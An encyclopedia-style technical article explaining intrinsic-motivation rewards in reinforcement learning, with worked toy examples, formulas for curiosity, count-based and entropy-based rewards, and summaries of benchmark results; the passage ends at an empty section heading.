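# Training general-purpose reinforcement learning agents with task-independent rewards, and the behaviours they develop

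## Reinforcement learning with no task: terms and set-up

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal, called the reward. Engineers usually write the reward for one job, such as scoring points in a video game or moving a robot's hand towards a cup, and the resulting agent tends to be good at that job and little else. Research that began around 1990 uses more general rewards. The agent gets reward for encountering something it failed to predict, reaching places it has rarely visited, or affecting its surroundings. The same formula works in a maze, a video game or a simulated body. Researchers hope that an agent trained this way will gain knowledge and skills it can later apply to many tasks, much as children learn from play.

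### The reinforcement learning loop

At each time step *t*, the environment is in some state *s*ₜ and the agent picks an action *a*ₜ. The environment then moves to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁, and the agent receives a reward *r*ₜ₊₁. The agent picks its actions according to a policy, π(*a*|*s*), which gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. Often the agent cannot observe the whole state (a camera does not show what lies behind a wall), so the policy takes observations as input instead.

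In a small invented example, ten cells lie in a row, numbered 0 to 9, with a wall at each end. The agent stands in one cell and has three actions: left, right and press. Moving into a wall leaves it where it is. Pressing toggles a lamp in cell 4 if the agent is there, and otherwise does nothing. Cell 7 holds a television that shows one of eight pictures at each step, chosen uniformly at random regardless of what the agent does. The agent always observes its cell number and whether the lamp is on, but it sees the picture only while it is in cell 7.

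Suppose now that someone wants the agent in cell 9 and writes a reward of 1 for arriving there, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. An agent that looked only one step ahead would learn nothing useful in cell 3, where every action earns 0. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore maximise the return, a sum over all future rewards in which later ones count for less. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual formula:

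*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and the closer γ is to 1, the more weight later rewards get. The value function *V*(*s*) is the average return the agent can expect if it starts in state *s* and follows its policy. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that always moves right, cell 8 has value 1, cell 7 has value 0.9 and cell 6 has value 0.81. Each value is the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. This relation, the Bellman equation, lets an algorithm improve its estimates after each step, without waiting for the episode to end.

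### What makes a reward task-independent

None of this depends on where the reward comes from. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) describes the agent as only the part of a robot or animal that learns from reward, and warns against equating it with the whole. The agent's "environment" includes other parts of the same machine. A module that compares the robot's predictions with its sensor readings and outputs the difference as a reward is therefore part of the environment. The learning algorithm treats this reward like any other.

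A reward is task-independent if its formula refers to no particular task and is the same in every environment. One example is 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits to the current state, which works wherever a program can count visits. A reward of 1 for arriving in cell 9 is not task-independent, because cell 9 means nothing in a video game. Most rewards in this field are also intrinsic, meaning that the program computes them from the agent's own experience or learned models. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) adopts an earlier definition, in which an intrinsic reward compares pieces of information "independently of their semantics". A task reward, also called an extrinsic reward, is a fixed function that takes no account of what the agent has experienced before. Arriving in cell 9 earns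 1 every time, while the visit-counting reward falls from 1 on the first visit to a state to 0.1 on the hundredth.

A game score is the clearest example of a task reward. Human-preference models, which AI companies use to train chatbots, are harder to classify. These networks learn from people's comparisons of pairs of outputs to predict which output they would prefer. One model can score answers to many different questions, so it is much broader than a game score. But it measures people's judgement of a good answer, which has to come from outside the agent, and a model trained on chatbot answers cannot be applied to a maze. RLBrew's *Workshop on Reinforcement Learning Beyond Rewards* (2026) accordingly lists preferences, rankings and expert examples together as signals from which an agent can learn intent, and lists intrinsic reward and skill discovery separately.

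An intrinsic reward can also serve as a bonus on top of a task reward. Aubret and colleagues describe the weighted sum of the two, *r* = α*r*ᵢₙₜ + β*r*ₑₓₜ, as the main way of bringing intrinsic reward into reinforcement learning. The bonus helps most where task rewards are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent scores only when it finds an object or reaches a room's exit, and an agent that tries actions at random hardly ever does either. The bonus gives it something to learn from before it scores. Even if the bonus formula is general, much of the trained agent's behaviour still comes from the task reward. One can attribute the behaviour to the intrinsic reward alone only when β = 0, and much of the evidence for particular formulas comes from experiments in which β was not 0.

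Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, conclude from an evolutionary perspective that no hard and fast feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards, which lie on a continuum. Even with a general reward formula, the designer still decides what the agent observes, how long an episode lasts and what ends it. If the ten-cell agent could not observe the lamp, no reward computed from its observations would give it a reason to press.

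### Entropy and mutual information

Many task-independent rewards are estimates of one of two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For an outcome *X* that takes the value *x* with probability *p*(*x*),

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

The television shows each of its eight pictures with probability 1/8, so its entropy is −8 × (1/8) × log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits, as Belikov (2026) notes in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that divides its time evenly among the ten cells therefore has a position entropy of about 3.32 bits, and one that never leaves cell 0 has a position entropy of zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

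Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*),

where *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the entropy of *X* that remains, on average, once *Y* is known. Put the agent in cell 4 with the lamp off, and let it toss a fair coin to decide between pressing and moving left. Before the toss the lamp's next state is an even bet, with an entropy of 1 bit. Once the action is known nothing remains uncertain, so the mutual information between action and lamp is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The same sum for the action and the television's next picture is 3 − 3 = 0. The television is the most unpredictable thing in this world and the agent has no influence on it whatever, which is why rewards built on the two quantities can lead to very different behaviour.

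Mutual information is symmetric, so seeing the lamp reduces uncertainty about the action by as much as knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the lamp. Designers therefore estimate whichever direction is easier. Belikov observes that guessing the action from its result is usually easier than predicting the result, because there are fewer actions than possible next states.

### Pretraining without a task reward, then adaptation

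An agent with no task has no score, so it is hard to tell whether it has learned anything worthwhile. Researchers usually test this with a two-phase experiment. In the first phase, reward-free pretraining, the agent trains on an intrinsic reward instead of a task reward. In the second, adaptation, the researchers specify a task and measure how well the agent does on it with no practice (zero-shot) or after a small, fixed amount of practice (few-shot).

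*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) sets out a standard version of the procedure. The agent begins with randomly initialised networks. At each step it acts, with a little noise added to the action, and stores what happened. The algorithm draws batches from the store, computes their intrinsic reward and updates the policy. The researchers save copies of the agent after 100,000, 500,000, one million and two million steps. For each of twelve tasks, they then load a saved copy, empty the store, switch to the task reward and train for 100,000 more steps, 5% of the longest pretraining, before measuring performance.

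In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, by Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, and train their policies on sequences that this model generates. For the few-shot tests, Keller and colleagues discard the task policy and keep only the world model and the stored experience. A new policy first trains inside the frozen model, and the agent then practises the task for 200,000 steps with a simulated walker or 500,000 in a survival game. A good result is evidence about the model and the data the agent gathered. In Laskin and colleagues' version, it may equally come from a pretrained policy that happened to start close to the right movements.

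In Keller and colleagues' zero-shot tests, a separate network learns to predict the task reward while the agent explores, without influencing the exploration or the world model. A task policy then trains inside the world model on these predicted rewards and is tested before it has practised in the real environment. "Zero-shot" therefore means that the agent has had no practice directed at the task in the real environment, although the system has had information about what the task rewards.

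A handful of test environments recur throughout this literature:

- Atari games are video games from an old home console, which agents usually play from the screen image.
- The DeepMind Control suite is a set of physics simulations in which the agent moves the joints of simple bodies, among them a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, from joint readings or a camera image.
- Simulated mazes let researchers divide the floor into a grid and count how many squares an agent has visited.
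- Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game with a list of achievements, some of them simple, like waking up, and others that need several earlier steps, like making a stone pickaxe.
- Craftax is a much faster rewrite of Crafter. Its Classic version keeps to the original game, and Keller and colleagues use that one. The full version adds elements of the dungeon game NetHack, and the agents in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) trained in it for a billion steps.

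### Origins

Psychologists had the idea before computer scientists did. In 1959 Robert White argued that drives such as hunger could not explain why animals explore and play. He argued that these activities serve an animal's need for competence, meaning the ability to deal effectively with its environment. Barto says White greatly influenced his own group. He includes Douglas Lenat's AM (1976), which used hand-written rules of "interestingness" to direct its search, among the early programs.

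Jürgen Schmidhuber brought curiosity into reinforcement learning. In his first version, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, a controller earned reward in proportion to the errors of a world model. As the model learned, the errors shrank, so did the reward, and the controller moved on, which he called boredom. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that such a controller gets stuck in random parts of the environment, where the errors never shrink. Later writers call this the noisy-television problem. He proposed rewarding the change in the reliability of the model's predictions instead, so that the agent would seek out situations from which it could still learn. In a two-dimensional world of 100 states, with some reactions random and others fixed, the model's error on the fixed ones fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

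Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues applied the principle to robots meant to develop somewhat as infants do. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) presents Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, a mechanism that steers a robot towards situations in which its predictions are improving fastest, and so away from those that are too predictable or too unpredictable. *The Playground Experiment*, an earlier paper by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, reports a test of the mechanism on a physical robot. The robot's activities grew more complex in a developmental sequence that nobody had programmed.

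Satinder Singh and Andrew Barto started from White's idea of competence. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) used internal reward to make an agent build a hierarchy of reusable skills. Stout, Konidaris and Barto, in a later paper with the same title, described the aim as broad competence acquired "in a task-nonspecific manner". This school and Schmidhuber's disagreed about what curiosity is for. Barto held that control must have mattered more than prediction in the evolution of cognition, and that prediction is useful only because it helps control. Schmidhuber, as Barto reads him, would say that control is a by-product of the effort to predict better.

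### Three families of reward

The way researchers now sort the formulas reflects that disagreement. Keller and colleagues compare 24 of them, grouped into three families. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) train a simulated fruit fly with 20 methods, which they sort into the same families.

Curiosity rewards measure how wrong the agent's predictions are, how uncertain its models are, or how fast its predictions are improving. In the ten-cell world, an agent with this kind of reward earns it at the lamp until it has learned what pressing does. Entropy rewards depend on where the agent has been, not on whether it understands what it finds there. After a long stay in cells 0 to 3, the agent earns more in cell 8 than in cell 2, although it could predict the walk. Competency rewards measure the link between what the agent chooses and what follows.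 The lamp contributes to this kind of reward because pressing reliably switches it, while the television's picture contributes nothing. This family includes empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent's actions can have on later states, and rewards for learning a set of distinguishable skills. Laskin and colleagues use older names for the three families: knowledge-based, data-based and competence-based.

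Both recent papers describe the categories as a convenience, and some methods fit more than one. Keller and colleagues classify state marginal matching, which trains the agent to bring the distribution of states it visits closer to a chosen one, as an entropy method. Laskin and colleagues put it under competence but say it would also fit under data.

Agents that set their own goals can use criteria from any of the three families. Such an agent has a goal-conditioned policy, π(*a*|*s*,*g*), which takes a goal *g* along with the state *s*, and the agent earns reward for getting close to the goal. Aubret and colleagues give the example of a maze in which every position can be a goal. The agent also needs a way to choose its next goal, since the reward only measures closeness to the current one. It might pick a position it has rarely visited, a situation in which its predictions are improving,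 or an outcome it can achieve only some of the time. Each of these criteria comes from a different family.

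## Rewards for surprise and for learning

Curiosity rewards, the oldest of the three families, depend on a model that learns alongside the agent. Early in training, when the model has learned little, its error, uncertainty and rate of improvement tend to be high in the same places. These three measures diverge once the agent encounters something that no model can predict.

### Prediction error

The simplest curiosity reward is the size of the model's mistake. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used it to train agents in 54 environments with no task reward. Each step runs as follows:

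1. The agent sees an observation *x*ₜ and takes an action *a*ₜ.
2. A network *f*, the forward model, predicts the representation of the next observation.
3. The next observation *x*ₜ₊₁ arrives, and another network, φ, turns it into its actual representation.
4. The agent receives the squared distance between the two as its reward.
5. The program trains *f* on what happened, so that the same event earns less next time.

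In symbols, the reward is

*r*ₜ = ‖*f*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − φ(*x*ₜ₊₁)‖².

In the ten-cell world, 1 stands for a lit lamp and 0 for an unlit one. A model with no data on pressing predicts 0.5, so its error is 0.5 whether or not the lamp lights, and a press earns a reward of 0.25. After enough presses, the model predicts the lamp correctly and the reward falls to 0. A more general form of the reward is the surprisal, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. For the lamp, surprisal falls from 1 bit to 0.

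The choice of φ matters because the agent gets no reward for details that the representation leaves out. Without φ, the forward model has to predict raw pixels, which Burda and colleagues found worked badly in every environment, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. They wanted a representation that was compact, kept everything important and stayed the same during training, but none of the four kinds they tried was guaranteed to have all three properties. A network with random, frozen weights gives a stable representation but may discard important information. A learned representation changes during training, so the reward for the same transition can change too.

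### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to learn φ so that it leaves out distractions. Its example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will appear in the image, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would keep watching the leaves, even though they don't affect it.

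Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module adds an inverse model. This network receives φ(*s*ₜ) and φ(*s*ₜ₊₁), the representations before and after a step, and guesses which action the agent took in between. The leaves do not help with the guess, so training gives φ no reason to represent them. The agent's own position does help. A forward model then predicts φ(*s*ₜ₊₁) from φ(*s*ₜ) and the action, and its error is the reward:

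*r*ₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(*s*ₜ₊₁) − φ(*s*ₜ₊₁)‖²,

where φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the scale. Both models train at the same time as the policy.

The original test used VizDoom, a three-dimensional game played from a first-person view. The agent earned a task reward of 1 for finding a vest in a map of nine rooms. From the nearer of two fixed starting rooms, the best route took about 270 steps. An agent without curiosity never learned the task from there, while one with the curiosity module always did. From the farther room, 350 steps away, the agent with the module succeeded in 66% of runs, and both the plain agent and one that predicted pixels always failed. Each result comes from three runs. Pathak and colleagues then repeated the test from the nearer room with 40% of the image replaced by white noise. The agent with the module still scored perfectly, but the pixel-predicting agent did much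 worse than before.

The white noise changed regardless of what the agent did, and the inverse model handles this kind of randomness best. However, the model may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. It also offers little protection against randomness that the agent's own actions trigger.

### The noisy-television problem

In the ten-cell world, pressing the lamp soon gives no reward, but the television in cell 7 never becomes predictable. Even the best model has a surprisal of 3 bits there at every step, which is the entropy of the picture. With a discount factor of 0.9, standing in front of the television gives a return of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 bits, so an agent rewarded for surprisal will go to cell 7 and stay there.

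Squared error has the same flaw. Suppose each picture is represented by a list of eight numbers, with a 1 in that picture's place and 0 elsewhere. The best prediction is 1/8 in every place, and its squared error is always (7/8)² + 7 × (1/8)² = 0.875. More generally, Burda and colleagues note that if transitions are random, even a perfect model yields an average reward equal to the entropy of the transition. They add that the same problem can arise without true randomness if the model is weak or the agent sees only part of the state.

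The researchers had not noticed the effect in their games, so they built an environment to produce it. The agent started in a maze of nine rooms, as far as possible from a goal that carried a task reward of 1. Agents never reached the goal with the task reward alone, but usually did when curiosity was added. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The television drastically slowed learning whether the representation came from a frozen random network or an inverse model, although in long runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. The inverse model was little help because a change of channel shows that the agent pressed the button, so including the screen in φ helps the model predict the agent's action.

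These agents also earned reward at the goal, so the test measured how much the television delayed them in reaching it. An agent with no task reward would have had even less reason to leave the television.

### Random network distillation

One remedy is to give the model something to predict that is never random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use a target network *g* that starts with random weights and never trains. It turns each observation into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. A predictor network ĝ learns to reproduce those numbers on the observations the agent collects, and the reward is its error:

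*r*ₜ = ‖ĝ(*x*ₜ₊₁) − *g*(*x*ₜ₊₁)‖².

The predictor's error is small for observations like those already seen and large for unfamiliar ones. Its task is to match a fixed function of the current observation, not to predict the next one. Since the two networks can have the same design, an exact match is possible in principle.

Burda and colleagues tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*. With no game score in the reward, the agent consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. With the score added, it averaged 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm without a bonus averaged 2,497, and the average human score was 4,753. An agent whose bonus came from errors in predicting the next observation averaged only 400, and it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. In this version of the game the console sometimes repeats the previous action at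 random, so an agent near a doorway cannot know whether its next step will take it through. The doorway had become a noisy television that nobody had put there. Elsewhere the gains were less regular: random network distillation did no better than the plain algorithm on *Solaris*, and neither found any positive reward in *Pitfall!*

The method removes randomness from the prediction problem but still treats every unfamiliar image as new. This is harmless in the ten-cell world, because the predictor can learn all eight pictures, but a screen of static that never repeats would keep supplying new images. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) also points out that the method needs a suitable initialisation of the random network and that the reward fades as the predictor learns to generalise.

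### Disagreement between models

Another remedy is to train several models and reward the agent where their predictions differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five forward models with different initial weights, each training on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

*r*ₜ = average over *i* of ‖*f*ᵢ(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *f̄*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)‖²,

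where *f̄* is the mean prediction. At the lamp the models disagree until they have seen enough presses, and then they all predict the same result. At the television they all end up predicting 1/8 for every picture. Each model is still wrong by 0.875, but they are wrong in the same way, so the variance is zero.

In a small test with images of handwritten digits, a 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Once the models had seen enough examples, disagreement fell almost to zero for both, whereas prediction error stayed higher for the random case. Pathak and colleagues then compared the two rewards in the maze with the television and remote control. Disagreement and prediction error did about equally well without the television, but disagreement did better when it was present.

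The reward also does not depend on the next observation, so a program can compute it before the agent acts and adjust the policy directly to increase it. Pathak and colleagues used this to train a real robot arm. After 700 interactions with objects, the arm touched objects it had not encountered in training on 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. The prediction-error policy also used a slower learning method, so its lower result may not be due to the reward alone. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) introduced Plan2Explore, which computes disagreement inside a learned world model and trains the policy on imagined sequences. The agent can then head for places where its models disagree without first having to reach them by accident.

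The models also disagree in their predictions about the television until they have seen enough of it to settle on the average, so the agent may spend much of its early training watching it.

### Information gain

Disagreement approximates information gain, which is how much an observation would teach the agent about how the world works. The information gain from a sequence of states is the mutual information *I*(*w*; *s*₁, …, *s*_T | *D*), where *w* is the unknown parameters of the world model and *D* is the stored experience. It measures how much seeing those states would reduce uncertainty about *w*. If the agent thinks it equally likely that pressing works or does nothing, the first press yields 1 bit. The television yields nothing once the agent knows that its pictures are random and equally likely.

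Calculating exact information gain takes too much computation for large networks. VIME, an early approximation, averaged 46.1% on the easier VizDoom task in Pathak and colleagues' comparison, while the Intrinsic Curiosity Module averaged 100%. The VIME result came from other researchers, who used a different learning algorithm.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, start from a flaw in Plan2Explore. Suppose the agent imagines a plan in which it presses the lamp twice. The models disagree about both presses, so Plan2Explore rewards both. Yet one press would settle the question, and the second would teach the agent nothing. Information gain takes account of this, because it scores each step given the steps before it. CIG, short for Conditional Information Gain, does so approximately:

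*r*ₜ = log(*K*ₜ + *n* − *O*ₜ).

*K*ₜ is the disagreement between the models at step *t*, *n* is the estimated noise in their predictions, and *O*ₜ is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already account for. The program finds *O*ₜ by checking whether the models disagree in the same pattern as before. If the disagreement is 1 and the noise is 0.1, the reward for the first press is log 1.1 ≈ 0.10. For an identical second press, *O*ₜ is 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91, and the reward drops to log 0.19 ≈ −1.66. Older methods such as Never Give Up also combine lifetime novelty with novelty within an episode, but their designers set the balance by hand.

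Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other rewards on twelve tasks, running each reward five times on each task without any task reward. Six tasks came from MiniGrid, a set of grid mazes in which the agent finds keys and opens doors, and the other six used simulated robots. Five of the twelve had a noisy television that responded to the agent's actions. In the three noisy MiniGrid tasks, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, random network distillation and APT, which rewards spreading out over many states, almost never succeeded. CIG and Plan2Explore still succeeded, and CIG did so more often. In one noise-free maze, CIG had about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore. Since the two used the same models, the difference came from the reward.

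CIG had the best overall score, but APT had about twice as many successes in a noise-free maze with obstructed doors. A method that multiplies disagreement by a bonus for novelty within the episode did best on a noisy button puzzle, and Joseph and colleagues could not explain why. All the methods trained on imagined sequences of about 15 steps. This put rewards for novelty within an episode at a disadvantage, because researchers had designed them for much longer real episodes.

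### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy was to reward the agent for improving its predictions. The television soon gives the agent no reward under this scheme, because the prediction error there stops falling. Researchers have since found improvement hard to measure with large networks. The obvious method is to compare the errors of an old copy of the model and the current one on the same observation, but a single comparison is noisy and can give a negative result even when the model has learned something.

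Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, replace the old copy with a second network. In their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), this network learns to predict how large the forward model's error was before its latest update. The reward is

*r*ₜ = (expected log error before the update) − (log error now).

If the squared error at the lamp falls from 0.25 to 0.025, the agent receives a reward of log 10 ≈ 2.3. A further fall to 0.0025 gives the same reward because of the logarithm. At the television, once the model has learned the odds, the two terms are equal on average and the reward is zero.

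Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and is zero only when the gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but their inequality is weaker than that, because it allows a larger reward to go with a smaller gain.

In a version of the digits test, LPM's reward fell to zero for both the predictable and the random images after about 150 training steps. A competing method, which estimates the noise and subtracts it, took about 400 steps. ETD, a method that rewards states far in time from those already visited in the episode, kept giving higher rewards for the random images throughout training.

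The next test was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. LPM visited 1,434 places when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph, the best results in both conditions. Without noise, ETD was slightly ahead with 1,276. Hou and colleagues also used a simulated car in a valley, with an extra action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each method reached, averaging over five runs:

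| Reward | Bins reached without noise | Bins reached with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| ETD | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module lost the most of these five, as expected when the agent's own action causes the noise. LPM lost the least. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version was small compared with its own standard deviation of 14.6 points, and it was well behind without noise. With game scores added to the reward, LPM was best in four of six Atari tests, which covered three games with and without noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. LPM's clearest advantage is therefore its resistance to noise, and a simpler reward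 may work better in an environment without noise.

### C-TeC and unpredictable futures

The rewards so far concern the present observation or the next one. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-TeC, whose reward concerns states further in the future. The reward is high when it is hard to predict from the agent's present state and action where the agent will be later.

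The method uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. From a stored sequence, the program picks a state and action (*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) and then a later state *s*_f, choosing nearer futures more often than distant ones. One network, φ, turns the state and action into a representation, and another, ψ, does the same for the future state. Training moves the two representations together if they come from the same sequence and apart if the future belongs to another example. The closeness of the two is their similarity score, and the reward is its negative, which is the distance between them:

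*r*ₜ = ‖φ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − ψ(*s*_f)‖.

If the networks learned the true probabilities perfectly, the average reward would be the sum of two terms:

*H*(*S*_f | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + average of log *p*(*s*_f).

Mohamed and colleagues call the first term surprise and the second familiarity. Surprise is the entropy of the possible futures, and familiarity is higher when those futures are common in the stored experience. Suppose the agent has spent equal time in each of the ten cells. An action that is equally likely to leave it in any of eight cells has a surprise of 3 bits and a familiarity of −3.32, for a total of −0.32. An action that always leads to the same cell has no surprise and scores −3.32. If that cell made up a thousandth of the stored experience, the score would be about −10.

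The ideal formula therefore favours varied futures among states the agent already knows, which is an odd way to encourage exploration. Mohamed and colleagues explain that each run adds new states to the store, so the set of familiar states keeps growing. But the agent explored poorly when they replaced φ and ψ with a single network that scored the state, action and future together. The method's success must therefore depend partly on how the two networks represent the world, which the formula leaves out.

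In the main tests, which had no task reward, a simulated four-legged "ant" and a humanoid each explored a maze, and a robot arm could move a cube between bins. Mohamed and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds and counted the distinct positions that the body or the cube reached. C-TeC reached more positions than random network distillation, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and APT in all three environments. In 500 million steps, it covered about 2,500 positions with the ant and 230 with the humanoid. It also unlocked more achievements in Craftax-Classic than the methods it was compared with, and it covered every cell of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a noisy region. Fresh noise does not help the networks match a present state to its future, so training does not push them to represent it.

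The comparison with ETD was closer. The two methods did about equally well in the ant maze. C-TeC did much better in Crafter and better with the humanoid, though its humanoid results varied more between runs. ETD did better with the robot arm. Mohamed and colleagues tried several settings for C-TeC and kept the best, but ran ETD with its published settings, which may have favoured C-TeC.

An invented example in the same paper shows how the two rewards differ. An agent chooses between two branches. On one it moves steadily to the end, and on the other it has a 90% chance of staying put at each step. With the ETD reward, the agent chooses the slow branch, where neighbouring states are far apart in time. With the C-TeC reward, it chooses the fast one, because it soon reaches the end and stays there, so the futures on that branch closely match the stored experience.

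The humanoid's maze was U-shaped, and the researchers expected the agent to explore by following the corridor. The C-TeC agent instead learned to jump over the wall, which no agent trained with the other methods did. The jump raised its coverage score, which counted height as well as position on the floor, but the agent's reward did not include that score.

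## Rewards for visiting new states

Entropy-based rewards depend on how often the agent has visited a state or similar ones, so they can lead it to states where it would learn nothing about how the world works.

### Counting visits

The simplest of these rewards is the count bonus:

*r* = 1/√*N*(*s*),

where *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to state *s*, including the present one. The fourth visit to cell 8 earns half as much as the first. The square root comes from statistics. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the bonus falls as fast as the agent's uncertainty about the state. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, note that most theoretical results on exploration depend on this quantity.

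The bonus depends heavily on what counts as a state. Each of the television's eight pictures in cell 7 makes a separate state, so after 800 steps there, the agent has seen each picture about 100 times and still earns about 0.1 per step. 800 visits to an ordinary cell would have reduced the bonus to 0.035. If the screen never repeated a picture, the agent would earn 1 at every step.

Camera images and game screens rarely repeat exactly, so exact counts are nearly useless for them. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they derived from a density model. This model assigns a probability to each image, based on the images it has seen so far. The program records the probability ρ of the current image, trains the model on that image once, and records the new probability ρ′. If the model simply kept a table of counts, ρ would be *N*/*n* and ρ′ would be (*N* + 1)/(*n*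 + 1), where *n* is the total number of images. Solving for *N* gives the pseudo-count:

*N̂* = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If an image has been seen 9 times out of 99, seeing it again raises its probability from 9/99 to 10/100, and the formula gives a pseudo-count of 9. A model that generalises also gives a fairly high probability to new images that resemble old ones, so a familiar room with one object moved has a pseudo-count well above zero.

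Bellemare and colleagues tested the pseudo-count on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the real count, even though the cars were in different places each time. When they added the bonus to the score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent learned within 50 million frames to pass consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

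Pseudo-counts depend on the density model. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) used a neural network, PixelCNN, and listed conditions a density model must meet. For example, training on an image must never make that image less probable, and the model must learn more slowly over time. Without a task reward, pseudo-counts have done less well. In *Behavior From the Void*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) pretrained simulated robots on a count bonus for five million steps, but the robots then learned their tasks no better than robots with no pretraining. Liu and Abbeel suspect that estimating the density of raw pixels was too hard.

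### Maximising the entropy of visited states

Another approach trains the agent to spread its time as evenly as possible over the states it can reach. If *p*(*s*) is the share of time spent in state *s*, a reward of −log₂ *p*(*s*) averages to the entropy of the visited states. An agent that spends 91% of its time in cell 0 and 1% in each of the other nine cells earns 0.14 bits per step in cell 0 and 6.64 bits per step elsewhere, an average of 0.72. Spreading its time evenly would raise the average to its maximum of 3.32 bits.

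A robot's joints almost never return to exactly the same angles, so a program cannot find *p*(*s*) by counting. It can, however, measure how far a state is from its nearest neighbours among the stored states. Where the neighbours are far away, the agent has seldom been. Liu and Abbeel's method, APT (Active Pre-Training), turns each observation into a representation *z* with *d* numbers and finds its *k* nearest neighbours in a random batch from the store. The reward is

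*r* = log(1 + average of ‖*z* − *z*ⱼ‖ᵈ over the *k* neighbours *z*ⱼ).

Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, use a simpler version called RE3, which needs only the distance to the *k*-th neighbour:

*r* = log(1 + ‖*y* − *y*ₖ‖).

The reward is log 1 = 0 if that neighbour is identical to the current state, and log 10 ≈ 2.3 if it is at a distance of 9.

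Liu and Abbeel tested whether this reward produces exploration in the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*. After five million steps without the game score, an APT agent had visited nearly 27 times as many distinct console memory states as an agent rewarded only for staying alive. When Liu and Abbeel replaced the near neighbours used in the reward with randomly selected states, the median score after adaptation on 26 Atari games fell from 47.5 to 20.8, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance.

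APT's reward fluctuates in newly discovered places because the store holds few examples from them, and a random batch may or may not include one. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) introduces Proto-RL, which addresses this with 512 prototypes, learned points that spread out over the representations seen so far. The program draws four candidate neighbours for each prototype, so rarely visited regions have as many candidates as common ones. The reward is the distance to the *k*-th nearest candidate. Yarats and colleagues found that this made the estimates steadier. When they divided the true states into bins, Proto-RL's visits also had higher entropy than those of the methods they compared it with.

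### How the representation changes the result

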